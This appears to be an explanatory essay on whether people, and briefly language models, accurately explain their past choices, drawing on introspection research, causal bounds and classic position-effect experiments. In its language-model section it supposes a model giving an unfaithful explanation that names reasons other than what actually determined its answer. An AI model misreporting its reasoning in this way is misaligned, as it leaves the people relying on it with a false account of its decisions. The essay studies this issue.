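# How accurately people and AI systems explain their own past decisions

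## What it means to explain a past choice

A post-hoc explanation is an account, given after a choice, of why the person made it. People give such accounts all the time, and a good deal of social science relies on them. Investigators have asked people why they preferred a detergent or a political candidate, took up an occupation, married, divorced or moved house. Psychologists have tested for decades whether people's answers identify the real causes of their choices, and researchers now test this in AI systems too.

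Suppose Ruth has two job offers. A large insurance company offers the higher salary. A small dental software firm offers her a team to lead, and its office is a short walk from her flat. The small firm's offer arrives on Monday and the insurer's on Thursday. On Friday night Ruth writes to her sister that she is taking the small firm's offer because of the team and the walk, and that she thinks the firm has about a one in four chance of folding within two years. It folds eighteen months later. When a friend asks why she took the job, Ruth says the work was more interesting.

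Nisbett and Wilson (1977) opened *Telling More Than We Can Know*, their review of the evidence on how people explain themselves, with questions such as "Why did you take that job?" They observed that people readily explain why they like someone or took a job, but when asked how they came up with their mother's maiden name, they can say only that it just came to them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that the fluent explanations come from a source other than observation of one's own mental processes.

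### Cause, consideration and justification

The friend could be asking what caused the choice. A cause here is something that would have changed the choice if it had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Suppose that by Thursday Ruth had spent three days picturing herself at the small firm, and that she would have chosen the insurer if its letter had come first. Then the order of the letters was a cause, even though she never thought about it.

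Or the friend could be asking what Ruth consciously considered, which was the team, the walk and the salary. Considerations often help cause a choice, but they don't have to. Ruth thought about the walk, but she might have taken the job even if the office had been an hour away by train.

The friend might also want to know what would justify the choice, which is a question about good reasons, whether or not any of them motivated her. Philosophers make much the same distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates reasons that favour an action, reasons that motivate the person acting, and reasons that explain the action. It illustrates the differences with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has been faithful, so nothing justifies the murder. Her imagined infidelity motivates him, and his belief in it explains the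 murder. Ruth's case could be similar. If the founder told her that the firm had money for three years when it had money for one, then "they have three years' money" was a consideration, her believing it was a cause, and the claim itself, being false, was a poor justification.

How poor the reason is depends on an unsettled dispute. Objectivists hold that the facts alone determine what a person has reason to do, whether or not she knows them. Perspectivists hold that it depends on what she knows and believes. The standard example is a man who orders a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol that looks like one. Perspectivists think he has a reason to drink it. Objectivists think he has none, but can still grant that he acts rationally. Ruth and her friend may well both switch between these standards without noticing.

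The wording of an answer doesn't show which question the speaker thought she was answering. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) imagines three people who each picked the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say they chose the brightest pair. Sylvia did choose it because she believed it was the brightest, so her explanation is accurate even though her belief about the stockings is wrong. Roberto chose it because of its position on the table and came up with the brightness explanation afterwards. Swati was also influenced by position, but she took "why" as a request for a justification and gave a generally good reason for choosing stockings. "The work was more interesting" could likewise be an accurate report of the speaker's reason, an explanation she came up with afterwards, or a justification.

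*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection by drawing a related distinction. It argues that sceptics blame introspection for missing the psychological causes of a decision process, when its proper object is the process itself. On this view, Ruth could be right about everything that went through her head on Friday and still not know that the order of the letters had influenced her thinking. This seems a fair defence of introspection, but it does little to defend her answer if the friend wanted to know the cause.

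### Where the answer comes from

Ruth may be drawing on a memory of her deliberation. Nisbett and Wilson grant that a person knows facts about her own history and what she was attending to, feeling and planning, and mostly knows them better than any observer does. They doubt that she also has access to the process by which these things led to a choice. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know exactly how he had retrieved his mother's maiden name. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But that is an intermediate result, and it doesn't explain how he retrieved the uncle's surname. In the same way, Ruth may correctly remember thinking about the team, but that doesn't establish that the thought decided her choice. Her answer is true if it did, and false if the thought had no effect or if she is remembering a conversation from her second month in the job.

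Timing is also a problem. *Telling Just What We Know* argues that the sceptics confuse introspection with retrospection, which means looking back at a process once it is over. People may be able to observe something of their own thinking while they are deciding, but Ruth is looking back over eighteen months.

She might instead infer the cause from her own behaviour. She knows that she turned down a higher salary, so she concludes that she cared more about the work. An outsider with the same facts could reason in the same way, and the inference is sometimes sound. It fails when something those facts don't reveal, such as which letter came first, caused the choice that she attributes to her values.

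The remaining source is a general theory of why people take jobs, and Nisbett and Wilson think most such answers come from theories of this kind. In their example, a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, found a plausible answer, and then checked his private information only enough to confirm that his worst enemies weren't there. Ruth would be doing the same if she answered "interesting work" because that is why people join small firms, and then confirmed that the work hadn't been dull. Such theories can come from explicit rules ("I stopped because the light changed"), a culture's unspoken assumptions, patterns a person has noticed in herself, or, if none of these is available, a resemblance between the cause and the effect.

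These theories can still be good ones, and Nisbett and Wilson think they usually go wrong when people apply them to cases they don't fit. Nisbett and Wilson expect a report to be accurate when the real influence is easy to call to mind and plausible as a cause, and few other plausible causes compete with it. If Ruth had taken the only job within reach of a sick parent, she would give the right reason, and so would any neighbour. But a correct answer that anyone could have guessed is not evidence of introspective access, which means knowledge of one's own mental process that an outsider with the same public evidence lacks. Nisbett and Wilson therefore wanted to credit people with awareness of a cause only when their reports were more accurate than those of observers who had only a general description of the situation. This comparison is called an observer control.

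Ruth probably can't tell which source she is using. Nisbett and Wilson conjecture that people feel sure of a cause when the possible causes are few, salient and plausible, which can be true even when the cause they settle on had no influence. They also expect explanations to become more stereotyped over time, as people forget the actual circumstances and fill the gaps with theory.

### Six distortions

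Several well-known errors can occur in an answer like Ruth's. They are easy to confuse, partly because one sentence can contain more than one.

Suppose she says, "I always thought it was fifty-fifty whether they'd survive," but she had written to her sister that the risk was one in four. This is hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome judge it to have been more predictable than they did, or would have, beforehand.

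If Ruth says that taking the job was a stupid decision only because the firm failed, she shows outcome bias, which means giving a result more weight in judging a decision than is justified by what it reveals about the decision. Results do sometimes reveal something relevant. If the collapse brings to light that the firm's published accounts showed heavy losses and that Ruth never opened them, it is fair to think less of the decision.

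Choice-supportive memory would have the opposite effect, leading Ruth to remember the option she chose as better, and the one she rejected as worse, than they were. She might recall the two salaries as about equal, remember the insurer's pension plan as the small firm's, or forget that the insurer had also offered her a team. She can show this and hindsight bias together by saying, "I knew it was a gamble, but the money was just as good."

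Self-serving attribution means crediting oneself for successes and blaming circumstances for failures. Ruth's explanation, "I chose well, and then the investors panicked", might be an example, but it might also be true. Self-serving attribution is more likely if she would have credited a success to her skill at picking companies, so the error is hard to identify from a single outcome.

Recall bias is an error in memory reports that differs systematically between groups, so it can't be detected in a single answer. Epidemiologists encountered it when comparing the memories of sick and healthy people. Ruth, searching for warning signs, remembers that the founder dodged a question about money. A man who joined a similar firm that prospered heard the same sort of dodge but has forgotten it. A researcher who questioned many people like these two would wrongly conclude that evasive founders predict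 failure, because people whose firms failed had more reason to go back over their job interviews.

Confabulation is a sincere but ill-grounded explanation. Clinically, it is a symptom of memory disorders. Bortolotti describes a patient, married for thirty years, who said he had been married for four months and accounted for his four children by saying they were adopted. In everyday life, people may confabulate when they don't realize that they don't know what influenced them. Ruth is unaware that the order of the letters affected her choice, so she gives "interesting work" as her reason. Bortolotti defines confabulation by its lack of grounds because an ungrounded explanation can still be true by luck. She adds that it often leads to further unsupported beliefs. Having said that the small firm's work was more interesting, Ruth may come to believe that the insurer's was dull, though she never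 asked what it involved.

### Knowing the real cause

Nobody can call Ruth's answer wrong without knowing the real cause of her choice independently of what she says. Her message to her sister mentions the team and the walk but not interesting work, which is evidence that her account has changed. But the message is itself an explanation, written four days after the first letter, and like her answer it doesn't mention the order in which the letters came. Nobody can test whether that order mattered by sending Ruth back to Monday and delivering the insurer's letter first. Listening to her more carefully won't settle the matter either, because how plausible her answer sounds doesn't establish whether it is true.

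Researchers check people's explanations of past choices in several ways. They expose a random subset of people to some factor and check whether those people choose differently from the rest. They secretly swap the option a person chose for the one she rejected, then ask her to explain a choice she never made. They also collect many choices from one person, estimate statistically how strongly each attribute influenced her, and compare the estimates with her own account. Others compare later memories with records from the time, or tell only some people the outcome. With a language model, researchers can edit the input and run the same choice again, and they can sometimes examine or alter the model's internal computation.

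Even when an experimenter plants a cause, its importance to a person's choice can be disputed. Nisbett and Wilson concede that many of the factors in the experiments they discuss may have been necessary for the response but not sufficient, so people who named some other factor as more important may often have been right. An experiment could show that the order of offers sways applicants in general without showing how much it swayed Ruth.

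### Language models

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It writes answers by adding one piece at a time. Its context is all the text it can use at that moment, including its instructions, the user's question and what it has already written in the conversation. Many models write their reasoning before the answer, in text called a chain of thought. This text can shape the answer because it is in the context while the model writes the answer.

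An explanation that the user requests after the model has answered can't have influenced the answer. The model writes it with the answer in its context, and perhaps with information about the outcome, so it is in roughly the same position as Ruth when her friend asks. Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's explanation names what determined its answer. An explanation written before the answer can also be unfaithful. For example, a model asked to choose between Ruth's two offers could write a page about salary and commuting even though the order in which the user listed the offers determined its choice.

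## Counterfactual tests of a stated cause

If Ruth took the small firm's offer because the work was more interesting, then duller work would have made her less likely to take it. In general, the effect of a factor X on choosing an option A is

P(A | do(X present)) − P(A | do(X absent)).

The first term is the probability that a person chooses A when someone has ensured that X is present, and the second is the probability that they choose A when someone has ensured that X is absent.

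### Setting a factor instead of observing it

The "do" means that somebody set the value of X, overriding whatever would normally have determined it. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) explains this with a causal model, a set of equations that each give the value of one variable from the values of others. To find out what would happen under do(X present), one replaces the equation for X with the chosen value and solves the rest. An experimenter can do much the same by tossing a coin to decide whether X is present.

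In a hypothetical group of 200 applicants, each has an offer from a small firm and one from an insurer. Half are already keen on small firms. Of these, 90% choose the small firm if its letter comes first and 70% if it comes second. Among the other half, the figures are 30% and 10%. If a coin toss decides which letter goes out first, 60% of the people who hear from the small firm first will choose it, compared with 40% of those who hear from it second, so the effect of coming first is 20 percentage points.

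Without the coin, the small firm might write early to people it got on well with at the interview. Say it writes first to 80 of the keen applicants and only 20 of the others. Of the 100 people who hear from it first, 78 choose it, compared with 22 of the 100 who hear from it second. Subtracting one from the other would put the effect at 56 points, nearly three times its real size, because most of the early letters went to people who were likely to accept anyway. Ruth has even less evidence, because she has only her own case. She knows that the small firm wrote first and that she liked it, but she can't tell from this how much hearing from it first made her like it.

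"Holding the rest fixed" should mean holding fixed only what the order doesn't influence, such as the two salaries and how Ruth felt about small firms beforehand. If coming first works by giving Ruth three days to picture herself at the firm, those three days have to change along with the order, because holding them fixed would hide the effect being tested.

### Absent in favour of what?

A test that removes a stated cause must also specify what replaces it. Suppose 60% of applicants choose the small firm when its office is a ten-minute walk away, 57% when it is a ten-minute bus ride away, and 35% when it is an hour away by train. The effect of the walk is 3 points compared with the bus ride and 25 points compared with the train. Ruth could be right that she took the job because of the walk if she means "rather than an hour on a train", but almost entirely wrong if she means "rather than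 a short bus ride".

The choice being explained also needs a contrast. A decent salary may explain why Ruth accepted the small firm's offer rather than continuing to look, but not why she preferred it to the insurer's offer, which paid more. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) includes both contrasts in its definition of a cause, so that X having one value rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. In an experiment, leaving a value blank also creates an alternative. If a researcher deletes the salary from a job offer, readers will probably guess one, and many will guess that it is low.

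### From the average to one person

The 20-point effect is an average, and very different populations could produce it. In one, 40% of applicants would choose the small firm whatever the order, 40% would never choose it, and 20% would choose it only if it wrote first. In another, 60% would choose it only if it wrote first and 40% only if it wrote second, perhaps because this 40% always prefer the offer they read last. In both populations, 60% choose the small firm when it writes first and 40% when it writes second. But among the people who heard from the small firm first and chose it, only a third in the first population did so because of the order, compared with all of them in the second. No applicant receives the letters in both orders, so the coin-toss experiment can't show which population is the real one. If half the applicants would choose the small firm only if it wrote first and the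 other half only if it wrote second, the average effect would be zero even though the order decided every choice.

Tian and Pearl call the quantity that matters for one person the probability of necessity, or PN. It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor, given that both did in fact occur. In Ruth's case it is the probability that she would have turned the small firm down if its letter had come second, given that it came first and she accepted. Write p₁ for the probability of choosing A when X is present and p₀ for the probability when X is absent. If chance alone decided who got X, then

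max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.

With p₁ = 0.6 and p₀ = 0.4, PN can be anywhere from one third to one. Tian and Pearl prove that these bounds are sharp, so narrowing them requires further assumptions or data.

One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that X never works against the choice. If the early letter never puts anyone off, PN equals the lower bound exactly:

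PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − p₀/p₁.

That makes it one third. Monotonicity is easier to accept for a higher salary, which rarely drives applicants away, than for the order of two letters. Courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubles the risk of harm. By the same formula, doubling the probability guarantees a PN of at least one half. Here the ratio is only 1.5, so the letters would fail the courts' test, although without monotonicity PN could still be as high as one. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) extends such bounds to factors and outcomes with more than two values, such as several salaries or a choice among several jobs.

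Knowing more about the person helps a good deal. Applied to each group separately, the formula gives a PN between 22% and 33% for the keen applicants and between 67% and 100% for the others. The early letter adds 20 points in both groups, which is a small part of the keen applicants' 90% but most of the others' 30%. So the order of the letters probably decided Ruth's choice if she wasn't already keen on small firms, but probably didn't if she was.

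Data about people who chose for themselves can also help. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over the death of a Mr A, who chose to take a drug. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who took the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who didn't. The simple formula gives a 12.5% probability that the drug killed him. Among patients who decided for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none of them had taken it. The non-users account for all 28 of those deaths, so both users who died would have lived without the drug. Sampling error aside, the probability that the drug killed Mr A is therefore 100%. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, but the example shows how far an average from a randomized trial can mislead about someone who chose to take the drug.

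It would be simpler to run the same person twice, which researchers can nearly do with a language model.

### When two reasons would each have been enough

Suppose that the team alone would have won Ruth over, and so would the walk alone.

| What the small firm offers | Whose offer Ruth takes |
|---|---|
| A team and a short walk | The small firm's |
| A team and a long journey | The small firm's |
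| No team and a short walk | The small firm's |
| No team and a long journey | The insurer's |

Removing either reason alone doesn't change Ruth's choice. Under the but-for test used in law, a factor is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, so neither the team nor the walk caused her choice. But at least one of them must have mattered, because without both she would have gone to the insurer. Philosophers call this overdetermination. An experimenter who removed one reason at a time would conclude that Ruth had made up both. Removing them together as well would prevent this mistake, but the number of versions to test grows quickly, and ten possible reasons make 1,024 combinations.

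Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition of "actual cause", the cause of one particular event, to deal with cases that defeat the but-for test. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later simplified it. In the simplified version, a factor's having the value it had is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

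1. The factor had that value and the outcome occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if they stay frozen at the values they actually had, changing the factor would have prevented the outcome.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

If the set in the second condition is empty, this is the but-for test.

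In Ruth's case the team is only part of a cause. With the walk frozen at "short", she takes the job with or without the team. Changing both reverses her choice, so the team and the walk together are the cause. Halpern reaches the same verdict about a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started alone. Earlier versions of the definition allowed other variables to take values they never had. If the walk were not short, the team would decide Ruth's choice, and vice versa, so those versions counted each as a cause by itself. Halpern sees merit in both verdicts, but his own distinguishes Ruth from someone who needed both reasons, for whom the team and the walk would each be a but-for cause. Under either version, "I took it because of the team" is true but incomplete.

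*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) pairs overdetermination with preemption. In preemption, two routes could each have produced the outcome, but one stopped the other from operating. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and smashes it, and Billy's would have smashed it a moment later. Similarly, suppose Ruth decided as soon as she read about the team and never looked up the address. Without the team, she would have looked at a map, and the walk would have persuaded her to make the same choice. The but-for test again fails to pick out the team. Under Halpern's definition, we can freeze the fact that she never weighed the walk. Then, without the team, she goes to the insurer, so the team was a cause. The walk wasn't, because no frozen fact makes it decisive. If Ruth later mentions the walk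 as one of her reasons, she is giving a reason that would have been sufficient but played no part in her decision.

One drawback of the definition is that what counts as a cause depends on which variables the model includes. If one adds variables to the forest fire model for whether the fire started from lightning alone, from the match alone or from both, the lightning and the match each become full causes. If one adds only a variable for a fire that started from the match without lightning, the lightning becomes the sole cause and the match is no longer part of the cause. The events are the same in both models. Halpern regards this as a feature, since the variables express what the person asking cares about, and Halpern and Pearl think people should argue about which model represents the world better. That is reasonable in general, but it is awkward for anyone checking Ruth's explanation,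 because whoever chooses the variables partly decides whether she was right.

Some cases also call for a judgement about what is normal. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The man survives. If the poison is held fixed, he would have died without the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of his survival in every version of the definition. That seems wrong, since nobody would have poisoned him without the antidote. Halpern can avoid this verdict by ranking situations by how normal they are and ignoring any less normal than what happened, but someone has to supply the ranking.

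Halpern also proves that deciding whether even a single factor is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of variables grows. He doesn't claim to have found the right definition and knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is right. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account. For most practical purposes, the but-for test is enough, as long as the experimenter has looked for backup reasons.

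### Which of the true causes people name

Ruth's choice had too many but-for causes to list. She wouldn't have joined the firm if it hadn't been hiring, if she had missed the advertisement, or if a better applicant had turned up. Like everyone, she names only one or two causes, and psychologists have studied how people select them.

In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) argued that an event brings to mind alternatives, and that people more easily imagine alternatives to something exceptional than to something routine. In one of their examples, two men each give a lift to a hitchhiker, who robs them. The first man almost never picks up hitchhikers, and the second often does. Most people expect the first man to regret it more.

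Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, applied a similar idea to judgements about causes, and counted breaches of rules as abnormal too. In one of their examples, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk, and assistants may take them but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and later the receptionist needs a pen and has none left. The shortage depended on both of them, but people tend to say the professor caused it. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that this tendency directs attention to the thing most worth changing. If so, it would also make sense for people to favour causes that somebody could have controlled, and for Ruth to mention her own failure to ask about money before she mentions interest rates.

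People can also give a factor less weight as a cause because it is abnormal. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and Actual Causal Strength*, modelled people as sampling alternatives to what happened, normal ones more often. The model predicts that people give an abnormal factor more weight when the outcome needed both it and another factor, and less weight when either alone would have been enough. Their experiments found this pattern. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, proposed that people imagine variations on what happened, mostly close ones, and pick the factor that correlates most strongly with the outcome across them.

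So it is unfair to call an explanation wrong merely because it leaves out a true cause. Ruth might name the team while her friend names the early letter, and both could be right. A counterfactual test can show that something Ruth named made no difference. If it did make a difference, the test can show she was wrong only if she claimed it was the only cause or the main one. She may well choose a different cause after the firm folds, because the founder's evasive answer about money, which seemed ordinary at the interview, now looks like the strangest thing about it.

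### "If only I had"

Ruth may think, "If only I'd asked to see the accounts, I'd have gone to work for the insurer." She imagines changing one thing and keeping the rest, as in a counterfactual test, but this doesn't test her explanation because she also supplies the result. She picks the factor to change, probably one that is easy to imagine away, and predicts her choice from the same beliefs about herself that she uses to explain it. Suppose she wrongly thinks she is careful about money. She will say she took the job because she thought the firm was sound, and she will also imagine turning it down after seeing the accounts. The two answers agree because both come from the same mistaken belief.

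Ruth also can't put herself back in the position she was in on Friday. That night she thought the firm had about a one in four chance of folding, and she took the job anyway. The accounts might have raised her estimate to one in three. It's unclear whether that would have changed her mind, and when she imagines reading them now, she already knows how things turned out. In regretting her choice, she also assumes that things would have gone better at the insurer, but she has no evidence for that.

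Counterfactual questions are legitimate. In Tian and Pearl's example of a lawsuit, the manufacturer objects that speculation about who would have lived is purely metaphysical, but the plaintiff wins because data from outside the courtroom settle the matter. Similarly, a researcher could show the accounts to a random half of a group of applicants and see how many of them still chose the small firm. Ruth's "if only" is a decent suggestion for what to test in such an experiment.

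### Whether a reason has to be a cause

So far this has treated Ruth's reasons as claims about causes, which is controversial in philosophy. Donald Davidson defended the causal view in 1963. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* puts his point, people have many reasons for acting as they do, but only one of them is the reason they acted. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, illustrates the argument with a woman called Amelie. It runs roughly like this:

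1. Amelie has two reasons to travel to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, and she goes only to meet Carol.
2. Something must make Carol, and not Steve, the reason she went.
3. The only thing that could do so is causation. Her wish to see Carol brought about the trip, and her wish to see Steve didn't.
4. So the reason a person acts on is a cause of the action.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and the argument depends on the third. Carl Ginet, who denies that reasons cause free actions, says that the intention accompanying the trip singles out Carol, because Amelie intends to meet her by travelling. George Wilson and Scott Sehon say that Amelie travels in order to meet Carol, and that this purpose doesn't reduce to causation. Capraru thinks that reasons cause actions, but he also thinks these replies meet Davidson's challenge, so he offers a different argument. People very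 often do what they have reason to do, which is expected if reasons cause actions but otherwise looks like an enormous coincidence. Wilson answers that it is a fundamental fact about agents that they wouldn't act without an objective. Capraru doesn't think this or any other non-causal explanation has succeeded so far.

Davidson's argument seems to make a strong case that reasons generally have causal power, but it doesn't show that the reason Ruth gave was the one that moved her. His view also doesn't imply that every reason passes the but-for test. Amelie went because of Carol, but that reason fails the test if she would have gone anyway to see Steve had Carol been away, which is another case of preemption.

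Richard Moran offers a rival view. As *Authoring choices and constructing the self* summarizes him, he argues that giving what we take to be our best reasons for an attitude contributes to a kind of self-knowledge that only the person herself can have, which he thinks of as authorship. On this view, a person who says why she wants something is partly making up her mind about whether it is worth wanting. She is making a commitment, not a report that could match or fail to match an earlier event. This view covers past decisions only if what is true of wanting is also true of having chosen. It works well for "Why do you want to lead a team?", because Ruth can still settle that, but less well for "Why did you take the job?", because no commitment she makes now can have caused a choice she made eighteen months ago.

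Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, question the usual view that confabulation undermines people's authority about their own minds because it misdescribes the state they were in before they answered. They argue that this view assumes people read their own minds in order to describe them. People also ascribe beliefs and desires in order to regulate how they will behave, and if self-ascriptions work this way, they concern future behavior as well as past states. When Ruth says she cares about interesting work, she gives her friend grounds to expect her to act accordingly and to complain if she doesn't. In later work, de Bruin and Strijbos separate self-knowledge, which depends on representing one's state of mind correctly, from first-person authority, the special standing of people's statements about their own minds. A person could lack self-knowledge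 on some occasion without losing first-person authority. That seems right, and it is compatible with everything Davidson said. Ruth's answer can seriously commit her to future behavior even if it describes the past poorly.

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, defends after-the-fact reasons on other grounds. He accepts that people often act first and then make up beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, but he seeks to explain why they go on to adopt them. For example, people think a horse is more likely to win once they have bet on it, which looks like a mistake. He argues that instinct, habit and social norms influence behaviour without any reasoning, and that natural selection and experience have made these influences useful on the whole. They therefore contain information that a person's reasoning lacks. When people invent reasons for their actions and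 believe them, they can use that information in later planning. An infant, for instance, pulls back from a ledge by instinct, with no belief about heights. If it then explains its action by concluding that heights are dangerous, it gains a true belief, even though that belief did not cause it to pull back.

The argument depends on the action having had a useful source. Cushman points out that if actions came only from sound reasoning and from errors, rationalizing would just spread the errors. Someone who wants the cookies in the kitchen but wanders into the living room would decide that the cookies were in the living room. Coming first in the post is doubtful evidence about a job. At most it might show that the firm was keen to have Ruth, and "interesting work" would be the wrong conclusion to draw from that. The source is worse in an example from Bortolotti. A director says she hired Tim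 over Arya because he was more confident and more experienced, when Arya had performed as well and had just as much relevant experience. If the real cause was bias, adopting the invented reason turns the bias into a belief about Arya. Bortolotti nonetheless thinks that confabulating can have benefits, since it supports people's sense of themselves as competent and coherent, which helps them gather information and pursue their goals. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions how solid the evidence for the phenomenon is. A direct test of Cushman's theory would be to stop people from rationalizing and see whether their later plans got worse.

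The three positions differ over when Ruth's explanation is mistaken. For Davidson, she is wrong if she didn't care about interesting work when she chose, or if she cared but didn't choose for that reason. She isn't wrong to leave out the order of the letters, because the order was never a reason. The same is true of the stockings' position in Bortolotti's example. The order may also have affected her choice by strengthening one of her reasons. If three days of picturing the team made Ruth value it more, the team was her reason and the early letter was an indirect cause. An experiment showing that the order affected her choice would not refute her explanation.

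If stating a reason is partly a commitment, Ruth goes wrong by saying something she doesn't mean, or by taking the next dull, well-paid job without feeling that she has anything to explain. Her answer would also be wrong if she offered it as an account of how she made her decision, which is usually part of what a friend who asks "why did you" wants to know. Cushman agrees that such an account would be wrong, since he calls rationalization a useful fiction. He would add that the fiction isn't useful if it leads Ruth to believe something false about small firms and act on it the next time she has two offers.

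## Experiments in which the cause was planted

Nobody can say whether the order of the letters swayed Ruth, because nobody varied it experimentally. A psychologist can test a possible influence, such as a hint, a noise or a list of words, by exposing randomly chosen participants to it and measuring its effect. She then asks the participants what influenced them and compares their answers with the measured effect.

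In four experiments of this kind, reported in 1978, Wilson and Nisbett found that people said things with a large effect on them had had none, and that things with little or no effect had influenced them a lot. Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review contains the most famous examples, some from other laboratories and some from their own small studies. For their own studies, they mostly looked for everyday judgements that gave people little reason to protect their pride, and they made sure that participants knew what they had seen and how they had responded. They admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But their own theories about what influences people were no more reliable than the participants' reports, since most of the influences they expected to have an effect had none, and many that they expected to have no effect had one.

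### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known study grew out of a failed attempt by Nisbett and Wilson to manipulate the smell of some garments, when they noticed that the garments' position affected people's choices instead. Posing as consumer researchers in shops, they asked passers-by which of four articles was the best quality. In one study 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and in another 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People favoured the article on the far right, and with the stockings they preferred it to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have affected it, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

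The 1977 review doesn't give the share for each position. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* (Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani) quotes the shares from Wilson and Nisbett's later paper as 12, 17, 31 and 40%, from left to right. Among 52 people, that would be 6, 9, 16 and 21 choices, which fits "almost four to one". Chance alone would produce a spread this uneven between 1% and 2% of the time. The study needed no random assignment, because the identical pairs differed only in position.

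These shares give a rough idea of how many people were wrong about themselves. A pair on the far right has a 40% chance of being someone's choice, and a pair in one of the other places has a 20% chance on average. The lower bound on the probability of necessity is therefore

(0.40 − 0.20) / 0.40 = 0.5,

and the upper bound is 1. So at least half of the 21 people who chose the right-hand pair did so because of its position, in the sense that they would have chosen another pair if that one had been somewhere else. The remaining ten or so may have been correct when they denied that position had influenced them.

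The lower bound depends on what "somewhere else" means. It is 70% compared with the far left, but only about 23% compared with the next place along. The sample is also small, so the true share for the right-hand pair could easily be 27% or 54%, which would put the bound at about 10% or 72%. But because the pairs were identical, it is hard to see why anyone would have chosen the same one wherever it lay, unless perhaps it had a crease or caught the light. Without some such difference, the true figure is probably well above half. The nightgowns did differ, so more of the people who judged them could have been right.

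Position may also have influenced people's choices through the reasons they gave. Bortolotti suggests that a pair's position could make it stand out, which one person might perceive as brightness and another as softness. Someone who said "It was the softest" would then be correctly reporting one step in the process, but would still be wrong to deny that position had an effect.

Later searches for the same position effect have had varied results. In *The Role of the Position Effect in Theory and Simulation*, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues tested whether people prefer the rightmost of several equally valued objects. Nakajima and colleagues describe this as a replication with mixed results. They also cite an experiment with athletic socks in which people favoured the right only when short of time, and a Californian supermarket study in which shoppers favoured the middle. When Nakajima and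 colleagues did their own count at Japanese supermarkets, shoppers facing four rows of an identical product took 127 items from the leftmost row and 181 from the rightmost. The difference is real but much smaller than in the original study, and the same formula gives a lower bound of only about 20%.

An earlier experiment by Nakajima's group suggests one reason for the variation. The researchers put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant, supposedly to monitor them, which led them to pick items off the shelves with the other hand. Those using the right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and those using the left hand took 63% from the leftmost. Hand use can't easily explain the stocking results, because people in that experiment only had to name the best pair. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that their shoppers habitually looked around before choosing, and so favoured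 what they saw last.

### A detergent and a pendulum

In another study, 81 students memorized a list of word pairs and later did what looked like a separate word association task. Some had learned "ocean–moon", for example, and Nisbett and Wilson expected these students to be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight cues they tried worked, on average doubling the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when asked why they had given an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

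By the same calculation as before, at least half of the students who gave the expected answer after a cue did so because of the cue. The rest, up to half, might have given it anyway, so for them "my mother uses Tide" could be accurate. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect, which is too few, but not absurdly few.

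The students credited the wrong cues. For each word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of people who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the cue had influenced. Perfect awareness would give 100%. The ratios ranged from 0%, where nobody reported a cue that had worked, to 244%, where more than twice as many people reported an influence as the cue was estimated to have affected. These ratios are imprecise, because ten extra percentage points among fewer than 81 students is at most eight people per word, and one or two more reports would change a ratio considerably. Still, such a wide range suggests that the students couldn't tell when a cue had affected them.

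Norman Maier's 1931 experiment is better evidence against the participants because the planted cause was so powerful. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together in as many ways as they could. They quickly found solutions such as lengthening a cord, but most couldn't find the one that interested him, tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

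Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of people in that position would have thought of the pendulum in the next 45 seconds without help, and that 60% did so with the hint. The probability of necessity would then be at least 92%. Almost everyone who solved the problem in that time would have needed Maier's hint to do so, and anyone who denied that it helped them would almost certainly have been wrong.

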